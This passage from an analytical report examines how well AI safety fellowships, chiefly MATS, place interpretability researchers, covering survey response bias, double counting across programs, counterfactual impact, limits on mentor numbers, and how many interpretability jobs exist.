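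More than half of the alumni didn't reply, so the true figure could be very different. If none of them had stayed in the field, the share of all alumni would be:

0.78 × 0.46 ≈ 36%

If all of them had stayed, it would be:

(0.78 × 0.46) + 0.54 ≈ 90%

The same calculation for employment alone gives a lower range that is just as wide.

| Outcome | Respondents | If no non-respondents had it | If non-respondents matched respondents | If all non-respondents had it |
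|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working or interning in alignment | 35 | 22% | 49% | 76% |
| The same, or researching independently | 56 | 36% | 78% | 90% |

People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share was probably below 78%. But some of the 85 people who didn't reply must have been doing the kind of work MATS was asking about.

The employment category is also broad because it includes interns. Answers about job applications suggest that fewer people found new jobs. About 39 respondents had applied for a job since MATS and passed the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer. If the rest did equally well, about 25 people, or 35% of respondents, accepted one. Some of these jobs may have been outside AI safety. Others in the employment category may have been interns, returned to an existing job, or found work without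 a formal hiring process.

People may do independent research by choice or while they look for a job. One respondent had applied for AI safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. A rate that counts this person the same as someone in a permanent post is a poor measure of whether the field can employ the people it trains.

The survey has no figure for interpretability. MATS reports only that interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among alumni who planned to stay in research. When a reader asked for the share working at AI companies, MATS replied that people on those companies' safety teams had generally chosen the alignment category, and that it was researching each person's workplace separately.

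### Five months after an extension

A smaller follow-up shows how much the results depend on which outcome is measured. MATS contacted fellows from the winter 2023–24 cohort about five months after their extension ended in July 2024. Interpretability made up 44% of that cohort's research. Of the 36 people in the extension, 18 gave information about their careers.

Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, but only one (6%) was at a technical AI safety organisation. Six were independent researchers, four were doing doctorates and three had no job. In the same retrospective, MATS also says that about 17% (which would be three people) had found work at established organisations. MATS doesn't explain the difference, but the larger number may include jobs outside safety. One fellow had joined a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models) in a technical role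 unrelated to safety.

Of these 18 people, 61% moved into full-time AI safety work, and somewhere between 6% and 17% got a job at an established organisation. Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded.

But five months is a short time to find a research job. Sara Price, who took part in that extension, has since joined Anthropic. Joseph Bloom, from the same cohort, now leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute. A follow-up after two years would probably have shown a much higher employment rate, though the small sample makes it hard to guess how much higher.

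### From 80% to 75%

In autumn 2025, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It repeated this figure when advertising its autumn 2026 program. On its website, MATS now gives a figure of 75%, which covers everyone who graduated before 2026.

This doesn't necessarily mean that people are leaving the field. MATS had counted 446 fellows by about the end of 2025. Without the two cohorts of that year, which had about 178 fellows between them, about 268 remain. The two percentages then imply:

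- Graduates before 2025: 268 × 0.80 ≈ 214 working in the field
- Graduates before 2026: 446 × 0.75 ≈ 335 working in the field

The difference is 121 people, or about two thirds of the 178 fellows from 2025. If the older group's rate stayed at 80%, the overall rate could have fallen just because the newer graduates had less time to find work.

When MATS advertised its summer 2026 program, it said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, but it didn't mention that this figure covers only older graduates. Applying that rate to all 446 fellows would give 357 people instead of 214.

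MATS doesn't say how it calculated either percentage, or whether it counted independent researchers and doctoral students. If it checked nearly every person's workplace, as it said in 2024 it was doing, the 80% would be much stronger evidence than the survey. It would also suggest that people who didn't reply to the survey did about as well as those who did.

According to the autumn 2025 announcement, the 80% includes more than 200 people at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and RAND, a policy research institute. That would be about 75% of the 268 older graduates, which suggests that most of them had joined organisations by then. But the list includes employers that mainly do policy, evaluations or security, as well as interpretability teams.

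Extensions make the newer figure harder to interpret. Of the 98 fellows in summer 2025, 75 continued into a further period of funded research, which for some could have lasted until about September 2026. Fellows in an extension are working on AI safety, but still as trainees.

### Why the 2025 survey gives no placement rate

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses the 123 replies, which came from a little over a quarter of all fellows. Alumni chose whether to take part. The analysis describes the sample as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful people, and treats the results as an upper bound on MATS's impact.

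The analysis breaks down 106 of the replies by cohort. Its "frontier lab" column ranges from 50% to 100%, but each percentage comes from only 4 to 20 people, so the column is weak evidence that most fellows get jobs at companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. In the smallest group, one person changes the result by 25 points.

The frontier-lab column works out to about 86 of the 106 people, and the neighbouring column puts about 101 of the same 106 at AI safety organisations. At least 81 people must therefore be in both, so the frontier-lab column also can't be a simple count of employers. The written summary gives a lower range for safety organisations than the table does.

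The row for the summer 2025 extension is the strangest because it puts all 18 respondents at a frontier lab, even though their extension was just beginning when MATS ran the survey. Some may have named their mentor's employer, or the analysis may have classified answers too broadly. The column is therefore not a reliable placement rate.

### Clay's 647 alumni

Public profiles avoid some of the problems of surveys because they don't depend on people replying. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of participants in nine fellowships. MATS was the largest, with 218 profiles. Several of the others train people for different work, such as AI governance at GovAI and journalism at Tarbell.

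Clay estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. This matches MATS's figure but only weakly confirms it. He extracted the data partly with AI tools and judged by eye who counted, without a formal definition. The dataset also includes people who were still doing a fellowship. People who stay in AI safety are probably more likely to list a fellowship on their profile than people who leave, which would push the rate up.

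Clay's data on movement between programs is more useful because it requires less judgement. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Of those, 80 did another fellowship before the one Clay was studying and 72 did one after, so 13 must have done both.

More MATS alumni had done another fellowship before MATS (15.1%) than went on to one afterward (6.9%). Clay found 13 direct links between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. The real numbers are probably higher, since people often leave short or less selective programs off their profiles.

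Clay was surprised that more than a tenth of alumni did another fellowship afterwards, and thought this looked inefficient. A reader replied that some people might need six months of funding and mentoring, instead of three, to change careers. This is plausible for people who change subject or mentor, but less so for those who take another fellowship because they can't find a job. The dataset doesn't separate the two groups.

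### How program totals count people twice

Suppose someone does a SPAR project, takes ARENA, becomes a MATS fellow and then joins an interpretability team. Each program can truthfully report one alumnus in a full-time job, so adding up their reports would count that person three times.

Of the 647 people in Clay's figures, 139 had taken two or more fellowship places, so the whole group had taken at least 786. Counting places instead of people would therefore overstate the number of people by at least 21%.

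Clay's own table has a smaller version of the problem. The rows for the nine fellowships add up to 665, 18 more than his total, probably because some people appear under two fellowships. But his list of the strongest links includes 43 between pairs of these nine programs, so the overlap may be larger than 18.

Even within a single program, adding up cohorts can count someone twice. MATS's cohorts up to summer 2025 had nearly 490 places in total, but MATS counts 446 fellows. Repeat participants could explain much of the gap. Thomas Larsen, for example, took part in both the summer 2022 cohort and the following winter's, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

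Training programs can report high success rates even if few participants get jobs, because a course may count entry to a fellowship as a good outcome, and that fellowship may count entry to another. TARA's figure for its graduates, for example, combines fellowships with jobs. Measuring how many researchers the programs produce together would require following individual participants across programs until they finish training, and counting each person once.

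### What is known about interpretability fellows

Nanda's stream has specialised in interpretability, so his fellows are the obvious group to follow. MATS credited him with about 50 alumni in 2025 and later with about 60. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, interviewer Rob Wiblin said Nanda had mentored about 50 people. Wiblin thought seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies and several others had important government or regulatory roles.

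Seven out of 50, or 14%, doesn't measure how many of Nanda's fellows become interpretability researchers. Wiblin was speaking from memory and didn't say what the seven worked on, so some may have moved to other subjects. He also gave no numbers for startups, nonprofits or universities, where a fellow could do interpretability full-time. The seven would not include Bloom, whose work at the UK AI Security Institute includes interpretability. Some of the 50 had probably finished only recently.

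The conversion rate also depends on who counts as an alumnus. Only about eight of the roughly 32 people in each of Nanda's trials reach the research phase, and the total of 50 probably includes only those people, since a few trials of that size would exceed it. If two people from one round later got interpretability jobs, the rate would be 25% for the research phase but only 6% for the trial. The lower rate is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to apply for the trial.

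Tracing every fellow in one stream would give a better answer, but Nanda's MATS page gives only a total, without names or current jobs. The MATS page that mentions Larsen features 13 alumni, and its descriptions of their current work mention interpretability for three of them. One runs a research organisation, one leads a government team and one calls himself an independent researcher. Of the 13, only the first two are clear cases of paid interpretability employment.

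MATS chose these 13 people to advertise the program, and they come from many streams, so two out of 13 shouldn't be taken as the rate for all alumni. These examples do show that a group can have excellent careers in AI safety while few of its members do interpretability.

### A rough range for MATS

For fellows who complete an interpretability project at MATS, a rough range is possible if the calculation has two steps:

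share in paid interpretability jobs = share in paid AI safety jobs × share of those jobs that are in interpretability

For the first step, a reasonable estimate is 40 to 70% about two years after the program. The lower end allows for a somewhat lower rate among people who didn't answer the 2024 survey than the 49% among those who did. The upper end is close to the rate for older graduates implied by MATS's count of 200 people at organisations.

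Perhaps 30 to 70% of interpretability fellows become full-time interpretability researchers. This range is a guess, because no program has published the figure. Former fellows have an advantage when they apply for interpretability jobs, but many of their skills are also useful in evaluations, AI control and ordinary engineering, so some may take jobs in those areas instead.

- Low estimate: 0.40 × 0.30 = 12%
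- High estimate: 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%

Between about one in eight and one in two interpretability fellows would then have a paid interpretability job after two years. That is between three and 14 of the 28 or so interpretability fellows of winter 2023–24. Wiblin's 14% is near the bottom of the range, which makes sense because it counts only people at frontier companies. But that count could include people in other fields, so it doesn't confirm the range.

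This judgement is about one selective program and shouldn't be applied to the others. ARENA and SPAR admit people at earlier stages, while Anthropic may hire its own fellows when their program ends. A single rate for all the programs would also group a SPAR mentee who works five hours a week with a full-time fellow who already has a doctorate.

### How many would have got there anyway

Even a perfect count of participants who take interpretability jobs wouldn't show how many would have done so without the programs. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 programs, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other similar group. Only two had published response rates for the surveys behind their results.

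Thomas-Walters argues that a job counts as growth in the field only if two things are true. The person wouldn't have got there without the program, and the employer wouldn't have filled the post with someone equally good. Suppose ten fellows get interpretability jobs. If four of them would otherwise have stayed out of the field, and half of those four posts would have gone to equally good candidates, the program has added two researchers:

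10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2

These numbers are only illustrative. No program has measured either share, and the second is particularly hard to estimate because it requires asking employers what they would have done.

Alumni's own opinions are the main evidence so far on whether MATS made a difference. In the 2024 survey, only 8% of those who answered questions about their job applications said MATS hadn't contributed to their progress. On publications, 78% said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But "possibly" is a weak claim, and MATS doesn't report the two answers separately. People also find it hard to imagine what they would have done without the program.

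In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that people this motivated are among the most likely to enter the field anyway. Her point is strongest for those with savings and existing contacts, because others who were willing to work unpaid might still have had no mentor.

Respondents to the 2025 survey most often said MATS had helped by improving their skills (32 mentions), followed by strengthening their résumé (30), giving them professional connections (24) and providing a mentor's reference (21). Better skills can enable someone to do a job that would otherwise stay empty, whereas a reference or a line on a résumé may only help one capable applicant beat another. These credentials can also save employers time.

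Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, thinks conversion shouldn't be the main measure of the program because its aim is to speed up people's development as researchers. He argues that researchers take a long time to train, and that without such programs many would apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answered their emails. If MATS brings ten people into interpretability a year earlier, the field gains ten person-years of research, even if all ten would eventually have joined anyway. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These gains are real but smaller than an 80% conversion rate might suggest.

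A fairer test would compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. Thomas-Walters suggests using mostly public profiles to check whether each person was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. The programs already have the application scores, though they may need applicants' consent to use them for research. Since these scores predict later performance poorly, the two groups should be fairly similar. The comparison wouldn't show how much the best fellows gained, because none of them came close to rejection.

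Kidd has resisted a stricter version, in which MATS would choose at random among good applicants. He argues that this could give the best mentors weaker fellows and that the results would take too long. Neither objection applies to a study of past rounds. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has investigated MATS's impact in detail but hasn't published the results.

For AI safety as a whole, MATS could usefully compare the later employment of applicants who received offers with that of applicants whom a mentor wanted but who didn't get in. In summer 2026, streams ranked 189 applicants and 126 received offers, leaving 63 in the comparison group. With groups of that size, a difference of about 15 percentage points would be distinguishable from chance. The comparison is harder for interpretability because its streams, not counting Nanda's, ranked only 41 people,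 of whom about 30 probably received offers. With about 11 people in the comparison group, the difference would have to be about 35 points, so MATS would need to combine several rounds to learn whether its interpretability places add researchers to the field.

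## Mentors as a limit on the number of places

The number of people a fellowship can train in a year is the product of three numbers:

places per year = mentors per cohort × fellows per mentor × cohorts per year

With 100 mentors, 1.1 fellows per mentor and three cohorts, MATS would have 330 places a year across all fields. That is close to the figure of about 300 fellows a year in MATS's job posting *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026). The formula is true by definition, so it doesn't show which number limits the total. If a program has money for only 100 fellows, recruiting twice as many mentors gives each mentor half as many fellows. MATS has moved in this direction, as its number of mentors has grown much faster than its number of fellows.

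### What holds each number down

Supervision takes time from mentors' own research. In the survey for *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 74% of mentors said mentoring took time from projects they were pursuing outside MATS. Some would otherwise have mentored for another program that winter, so recruiting them may have moved places between programs without adding any.

How many fellows a mentor can take depends partly on how they supervise. At that winter's median of two hours a week per fellow, eight fellows would need 16 hours. Nanda supervises eight fellows in four pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, so his scheduled meetings take six hours. Conmy's weekly group meeting takes one hour however many fellows attend.

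Fellows lose out when a mentor's time is spread more thinly, because many of them get much of the program's value from their mentor. In MATS's summer 2023 survey, 61% of fellows said that at least half the program's value came from their mentor. The following winter, 95% of mentors said that one more fellow would slow down their own projects, and 20% said it would take time from their other fellows. Practice may help mentors take on more people. One mentor planned to take two or three interns elsewhere the next summer, and thought that without MATS they might have felt confident taking only one or two.

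Extra cohorts take more of mentors' time than the formula suggests, because supervision continues into the extension phase. Suppose a mentor takes two fellows in each of three cohorts a year, and three quarters of them stay for a six-month extension. On average, the mentor then has 1.5 fellows in the main program and 2.25 in an extension, for a total of nearly four. Extension fellows need fewer meetings, but some mentors may still prefer to skip a cohort.

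Funding also limits the number of places. When MATS was raising money for 2026, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, or about $4.1 million for another cohort of 100. The current figure is probably higher, since a technical fellow can now spend up to $48,000 on computing alone. MATS lists its resource constraints as funding, office space, housing and research management capacity.

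### More volunteers than places

MATS turns away many people who want to mentor. For winter 2025, it had 87 mentor applicants, who expected to take 223 fellows between them, but it planned for 80 fellows. For summer 2025, it had 115 mentor applicants and 57 mentors. Kidd, however, has argued that training a researcher often requires an apprenticeship with "a scarce group of mentors", which is hard to enter.

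The 223 places include those requested by the weakest mentor applicants, so these numbers don't prove there was a surplus of good mentors. Advisors scored each applicant out of 10. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7, and some who averaged between 5 and 7. It set these cutoffs partly to ensure quality and partly to end up with about 80 fellows. With more money and space, it could have set them lower.

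But MATS also had a limited supply of suitable mentors. Some mentors it accepted took fewer fellows than it had offered them. MATS gave the spare places to other mentors and turned to its waiting list, but still ended up with 77 fellows, three short of its target.

A lack of money had kept the previous winter's cohort small, but MATS's retrospective on that cohort still repeats the program's general view that mentor time is its limiting constraint. Both can be true, because a good mentor's time is valuable even when the program lacks the money to use more of it.

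For interpretability, the surplus of volunteers was especially large. MATS broke down the winter 2025 figures by track:

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency (theory of how agents behave and interact) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

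Interpretability had the most mentor applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. MATS accepted half of the mentor applicants in the other four tracks combined. At that rate, it would have had 12 interpretability mentors. With the actual average of 2.6 fellows each, they would have supervised about 31 fellows instead of 18. MATS had only 80 places, so the 13 additional places would have come from other tracks.

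MATS wanted to reduce interpretability's share that year, which probably explains much of the difference. Advisors may also have thought less of the interpretability applicants, but MATS didn't publish ratings by track that would show this. The 18 interpretability fellows made up 23% of the cohort, a figure that isn't on MATS's summary page for winter 2025. The count of 18 shows that the number of interpretability fellows fell that year.

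### How MATS chooses mentors

For winter 2025, MATS relied heavily on outside advisors for the first time. Its staff listed about 100 candidates, invited about 30 and recruited the 12 who were available. Half of the 12 worked on some kind of interpretability, so a lack of expertise on the panel doesn't explain the low acceptance rate.

Advisors mostly rated mentor applicants in areas they knew, and could recommend a minimum and an ideal number of fellows for each. All but one applicant had at least three reviewers. MATS averaged the ratings, taking account of reviewers' confidence and conflicts of interest, and gave special attention to specialists' opinions when choosing mentors for neglected fields. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from research managers and former fellows to decide how many places to offer.

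MATS selects advisors, who select mentors, who select fellows. It calls this a "chain of trust". An error in choosing the advisors can therefore affect the choice of mentors and fellows. One reader objected that statistics about the advisors' fields gave outsiders little basis for trusting them, and asked for names. MATS replied that anonymity encouraged honest ratings, as in peer review. The reader answered that anonymous peer review was a recent invention with a poor track record. MATS later named 10 of the 12 advisors, including Nanda.

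Nanda also mentors at MATS, which excluded advisors' ratings of themselves. Less obvious biases are harder to remove in a small field, where advisors may know many of the applicants or favour research similar to their own.

By September 2026, MATS had a selection committee as well as advisors. It was also hiring a manager to propose how many fellows each mentor and research area should get, subject to approval from MATS's leadership. The manager would consider what returning mentors' past fellows went on to do, and would also seek out new mentors. This suggests that MATS still finds excellent mentors scarce, even though many people volunteer.

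### What research managers save

According to MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), research managers checked on fellows every week and, by late 2026, could also give feedback on papers or join a research team in a supporting role.

In the winter 2023–24 survey, the median mentor thought this service had given them four extra productive hours over the ten-week program. The mean was 8.9 hours because a few mentors gave much higher estimates. MATS also asked what size of grant would have been worth as much to them as the service, and the median answer was $3,000 and the mean $5,900. Judging by the totals, only about 15 mentors answered.

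The typical mentor gained four hours over ten weeks, or 24 minutes a week. Supervising another fellow at the median rate would take 20 hours, so this wasn't enough time to take one on. Together, the mentors gained about 130 hours, enough to supervise six or seven more fellows, about a tenth of the cohort.

Mentors who valued the service at $3,000 probably valued it for more than the hours involved. One mentor said that the manager's meetings brought up small problems and signs of dissatisfaction that the mentor would otherwise have noticed much later, if at all. When asked whether they would have spent the time to provide this support themselves, 57% of mentors said "probably not". The managers mostly gave these mentors' fellows extra supervision rather than replacing what the mentors would have provided.

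This support is also expensive. MATS offers research managers between $130,000 and $180,000 a year in Berkeley, and it needs more of them as the program grows. Forty percent of mentors with a research manager said the manager could have more research experience.

### Reliance on a few mentors

Nanda's 60 or so fellows are nearly a tenth of everyone MATS had trained by August 2026. His share of the interpretability fellows must be much larger.

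Nanda would be hard to replace as a mentor. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he finds supervising people really fun, while many researchers do it grudgingly. Another mentor with the same technical knowledge might want to supervise only two fellows.

If Nanda had withdrawn in winter 2023–24, MATS could have offered his ten places to other mentors, as it did with unused places a year later. That later reassignment was based on mentors' ratings, the number of fellows they wanted and the diversity of research. Under these criteria, an interpretability mentor's unused places can go to another field, so the interpretability group can shrink while the cohort stays the same size. Without Nanda, interpretability would also lose the training that his five-week trial gives to people who don't continue with him.

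Pooling mentors reduces this risk. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the megastream, in which mentors share an application process and often supervise projects together. If the main mentor leaves, a co-mentor may already know the work, whereas a replacement in a single-mentor stream would first have to learn what the fellows were doing.

### When fellows become mentors

Some fellows have gone on to mentor interpretability research. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus became a mentor a year after his own fellowship. Arthur Conmy, now at Anthropic, runs an interpretability stream at MATS. He had written several strong papers before he worked under Nanda, so his ability to mentor is not entirely due to the program. Joseph Bloom, another of Nanda's fellows, later supervised an interpretability paper at LASR Labs, a research program in London.

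Conmy and Bloom, who both mentor, are about 3% of Nanda's 60 or so fellows. The true share who mentor is probably higher, because nobody has published a full count. In his 2025 call for applicants, Nanda counted seven former fellows who do interpretability research at frontier AI companies and two who lead teams at the UK AI Security Institute. Many of them could probably supervise a newcomer.

People can start mentoring beginners quite early. SPAR accepts mentors with about as much experience as a MATS fellow, and Nanda thinks that someone who joined his team in the past six months can often mentor a newcomer well. Supervising a full-time fellow through a paper usually takes more experience.

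A simple model shows how much this could add to the supply of mentors. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real program. It starts with 20 mentors who each train four fellows a year. One in ten fellows becomes a mentor three years later, while some existing mentors leave each year:

mentors this year = mentors remaining from last year + (0.1 × 4 × mentors three years ago)

If nobody leaves, there are 20 mentors for the first three years. In year 4, eight of the 80 fellows trained in year 1 become mentors, which brings the total to 28. By year 10 there are 109. The table shows how the number in year 10 changes with other assumptions.

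| Fellows who later mentor | No mentors leave | 10% leave each year | 20% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 109 | 62 | 35 |
| 1 in 20 | 56 | 29 | 14 |
| 1 in 50 | 32 | 15 | 6 |

In the long run, the number of mentors grows only if more fellows become mentors each year than mentors leave. If each mentor takes four fellows a year and one in 20 fellows becomes a mentor, each mentor produces 0.2 new mentors a year (4 × 1/20). That exactly offsets annual departures of 20%, so the number of mentors settles at about 14 after an initial fall.

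The delay doesn't change this threshold, but it greatly affects how fast the number of mentors grows. If one in ten fellows became a mentor and 10% of mentors left each year, there would be about 212 mentors in year 10 with a one-year delay, compared with 62 with a three-year delay.

MATS had four fellows per mentor in summer 2023 and just over one in summer 2026. If each mentor took one fellow a year and one in ten fellows became a mentor, the new mentors would only be enough to replace 10% of mentors leaving each year. Spreading fellows across more mentors may give each fellow more attention, but it makes it harder for alumni to replace the mentors who leave.

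In the fastest-growing case in the table, other limits would apply well before year 10. If 109 mentors took four fellows each, they would need more than 430 places a year for interpretability alone, while MATS has about 300 for all its subjects. The model also leaves out mentors who were never fellows, and it assumes that enough alumni find jobs where they can keep doing interpretability research.

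## How many interpretability jobs exist and what employers ask for

Fellows can go on to mentor others only if someone pays them to keep doing interpretability. In 2025 there were probably between 120 and a few hundred such jobs. Employers report a shortage, mainly of experienced people, and AI agents seem to be strengthening the preference for experience.

### The field in September 2025

Technical AI safety organisations had about 620 full-time-equivalent staff, according to a September 2025 estimate. Its author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website. The same author's earlier estimate for 2022 was about 300.

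The author gave each organisation one research category and labelled ten of them interpretability:

| Organisation | Founded | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's university group | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's university group | 2022 | 5 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
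| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |
| Total | | 122 |

These 122 FTEs are about a fifth of the technical total. More than half are at Anthropic and Goodfire, so a mistake about either company would noticeably change the result.

Using one category per organisation can make the count of interpretability jobs too low or too high. Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs are under miscellaneous research, although it has one of the best-known interpretability teams. At least three of the 14 Google DeepMind publications listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) are about interpretability. The UK AI Security Institute's 50 FTEs are all under evaluations, including its model transparency team. But all 40 FTEs at Anthropic count as interpretability, even though the company also has safety researchers in other areas. The 40 may be only the interpretability team, or they may include some of those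 other researchers.

The count leaves out most academics. One university researcher objected that it measures how many people work at AI safety organisations and omits those who do similar work elsewhere, and the author agreed. The count also has smaller errors. It lists the nonprofit Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in another, and it includes staff at MATS, who mostly train researchers.

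Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that mechanistic interpretability had recently grown to a couple of hundred people. That is compatible with the lower figure of 122, since adding Google DeepMind's team and the academics missing from that count could easily bring the total to 200.

### How many posts the field adds each year

The author of the count fitted a curve to staff numbers since 2010 and found growth of 21% a year. Applied to the 2025 figures, that gives:

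- All technical AI safety: 620 × 0.21 ≈ 130 new posts a year
- Interpretability: 122 × 0.21 ≈ 26 new posts a year

The growth rate is uncertain. If the field doubled between 2022 and 2025, it grew by about 26% a year, which would mean 160 new technical jobs instead of 130. One reader thought growth was levelling off in 2025, but the author replied that the year wasn't over and that some new organisations were still to come.

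An average rate is especially doubtful for interpretability. Nearly half of the jobs (57 of 122 FTEs) were at organisations founded in 2024, which were less than two years old. One well-funded startup can add more posts in a year than the rest of the field, so far fewer could be added in a year without one.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count for late 2026 or published a total of open jobs. Growth of 21% would have brought technical AI safety to about 750 FTEs by September 2026 and interpretability to about 148. The interpretability figure could be too low because of Anthropic's growth alone. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tripled its total staff in a year, although sales, finance and recruiting grew faster than its technical departments. If its interpretability team only doubled from 40, it would have added 40 jobs, more than the 26 projected for the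 whole field.

### Fellows finishing in 2026

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of evidence on hiring, gives an estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing AI safety research fellowships in 2026. That is 15 to 19 fellows for each of 130 new technical posts.

This ratio is a poor guide to anyone's chances of getting an interpretability job, partly because the fellowships cover many subjects. Mechanistic interpretability made up 13% of SPAR's projects in spring 2026, and interpretability made up 23% of MATS's winter 2025 cohort. If the share across all fellowships was in that range, between 260 and 575 people finished an interpretability fellowship in 2026, or 10 to 22 people for each of the 26 new posts.

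Some people also take several fellowships. If the 2026 figure counts places rather than people, and fellows repeat as often as they did in Clay's sample of alumni, it represents about 1,650 to 2,060 people.

Jobs also open up when people leave the field. If 10% of the 620 left each year, employers would need about 62 replacements, which would bring the number of available jobs to 192. Moves between employers don't add to this total, because someone who goes from Goodfire to Anthropic fills one job and vacates another. With both corrections, there are about nine to eleven people per available job. The 10% is only an assumption, and many fellows are students who aren't yet looking for work. The estimate also depends heavily on whether it includes part-time programs, since SPAR alone takes more than 400 people a round.

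MATS's results suggest that the figure of 130 new posts is too low. Its published percentages imply that about 121 of its 2025 fellows were working in AI safety or security, which would fill nearly all of those posts. However, some of them were in policy or security jobs that aren't part of the technical count, and others were probably still in MATS's extension phase.

MATS's success rate can't hold for fellowships in general. If 75% of 2,000 fellows a year went on to work in the field, the field would have to take in 1,500 people a year, more than twice the technical staff counted in 2025. Even if the count missed half the field, most of those 1,500 couldn't find a permanent research post. Some of those who stay must be doing doctorates, independent research or further fellowships.

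### What employers told MATS

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviews mostly covered technical AI safety and did not treat interpretability separately. He published a summary of his impressions, without figures for how many people gave each answer.

Employers said their main problem was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. A senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so an organisation that grows too fast runs out of supervisors. It then looks for people who can choose their own direction and contribute immediately, and turns down junior applicants who might do well after a year of help, even when it has money to pay them. Some larger employers did have room for more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them hiring.

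Employers relied most on their own experience of working with an applicant and on recommendations from researchers whose judgement they knew, because a bad hire uses up scarce supervision. They gave less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references helped little because professors tend to praise all their students.

Fellowships can supply this kind of evidence, but some employers thought three months was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Others wanted work trials of only four weeks, which would let them see four or five times as many people but would produce less research. A month may be enough to see whether someone works well in a particular team, but showing that they can choose good research questions takes longer.

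Employers considered research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions and drop weak ones. Employers also wanted people who could find their way around a large codebase and knew when quick, disposable code was good enough. At the companies building the most advanced models, putting a safety method into a product is a separate job from research. An engineer in that job might have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies usually give these jobs to engineers they already employ, so fellows have a better chance of getting a research job.

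MATS has an interest in these conclusions because it offers employers the long observation and trusted references they said they wanted. The conclusions also rely on employers' own descriptions of how they hire. A comparison of successful and unsuccessful applicants would be better evidence of how much references matter.

Applicants without such a reference can still show their work. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* advises them to put independent research, thoughtful blog posts and open-source contributions at the top of their résumés. About half of the company's technical staff had no machine-learning experience before they joined, so a senior hire there can come from another field.

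Elsewhere, people who try this often find it difficult. In 18 interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety, one described a hiring process with eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The interviewees came from fields such as law, government, technology and healthcare, and few details concerned research jobs. Still, their accounts suggest that part of the senior shortage arises because employers struggle to judge experience gained in other fields.

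### The shortage of managers in 2024

MATS had done 31 similar interviews in early 2024 and sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing research program, Connectors develop new directions, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. Safety teams at the large AI companies had long backlogs of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff needed Amplifiers most.

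Many interviewees gave answers like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. MATS thought a single research program could absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. One reader doubted this and suggested that if 100 people were already working on interpretability, they had probably done most of the easy work.

Anthropic gave a similar account of its own interpretability team in April 2024. It considered managers its most important hires and expected a shortage of them to limit the team's growth. It had struggled to find anyone who had management experience and a research or engineering background and was enthusiastic about the team's work. This is stronger evidence about interpretability hiring than either set of MATS interviews because it concerns the field's largest known employer.

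MATS estimated that one new manager makes room for five to ten more researchers. On that estimate, four more managers could create 20 to 40 interpretability posts, about as many as the whole field was adding each year. Training more fellows wouldn't have the same effect until some of them could manage others.

By late 2025, employers still wanted Iterators and still lacked people to supervise them. The main change was that most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. In 2024, few organisations had wanted to hire Connectors, because the founder usually filled that role. MATS has not formally checked how well the earlier predictions held up, so the newer ones deserve some caution too.

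### AI agents and junior posts

A junior interpretability researcher might once have spent a week writing code to patch a model's attention heads, running it on several models and plotting the results. A senior researcher can now give much of that work to an AI agent. The researcher still has to decide which experiment to run and whether to believe the result, and those skills take the longest to learn.

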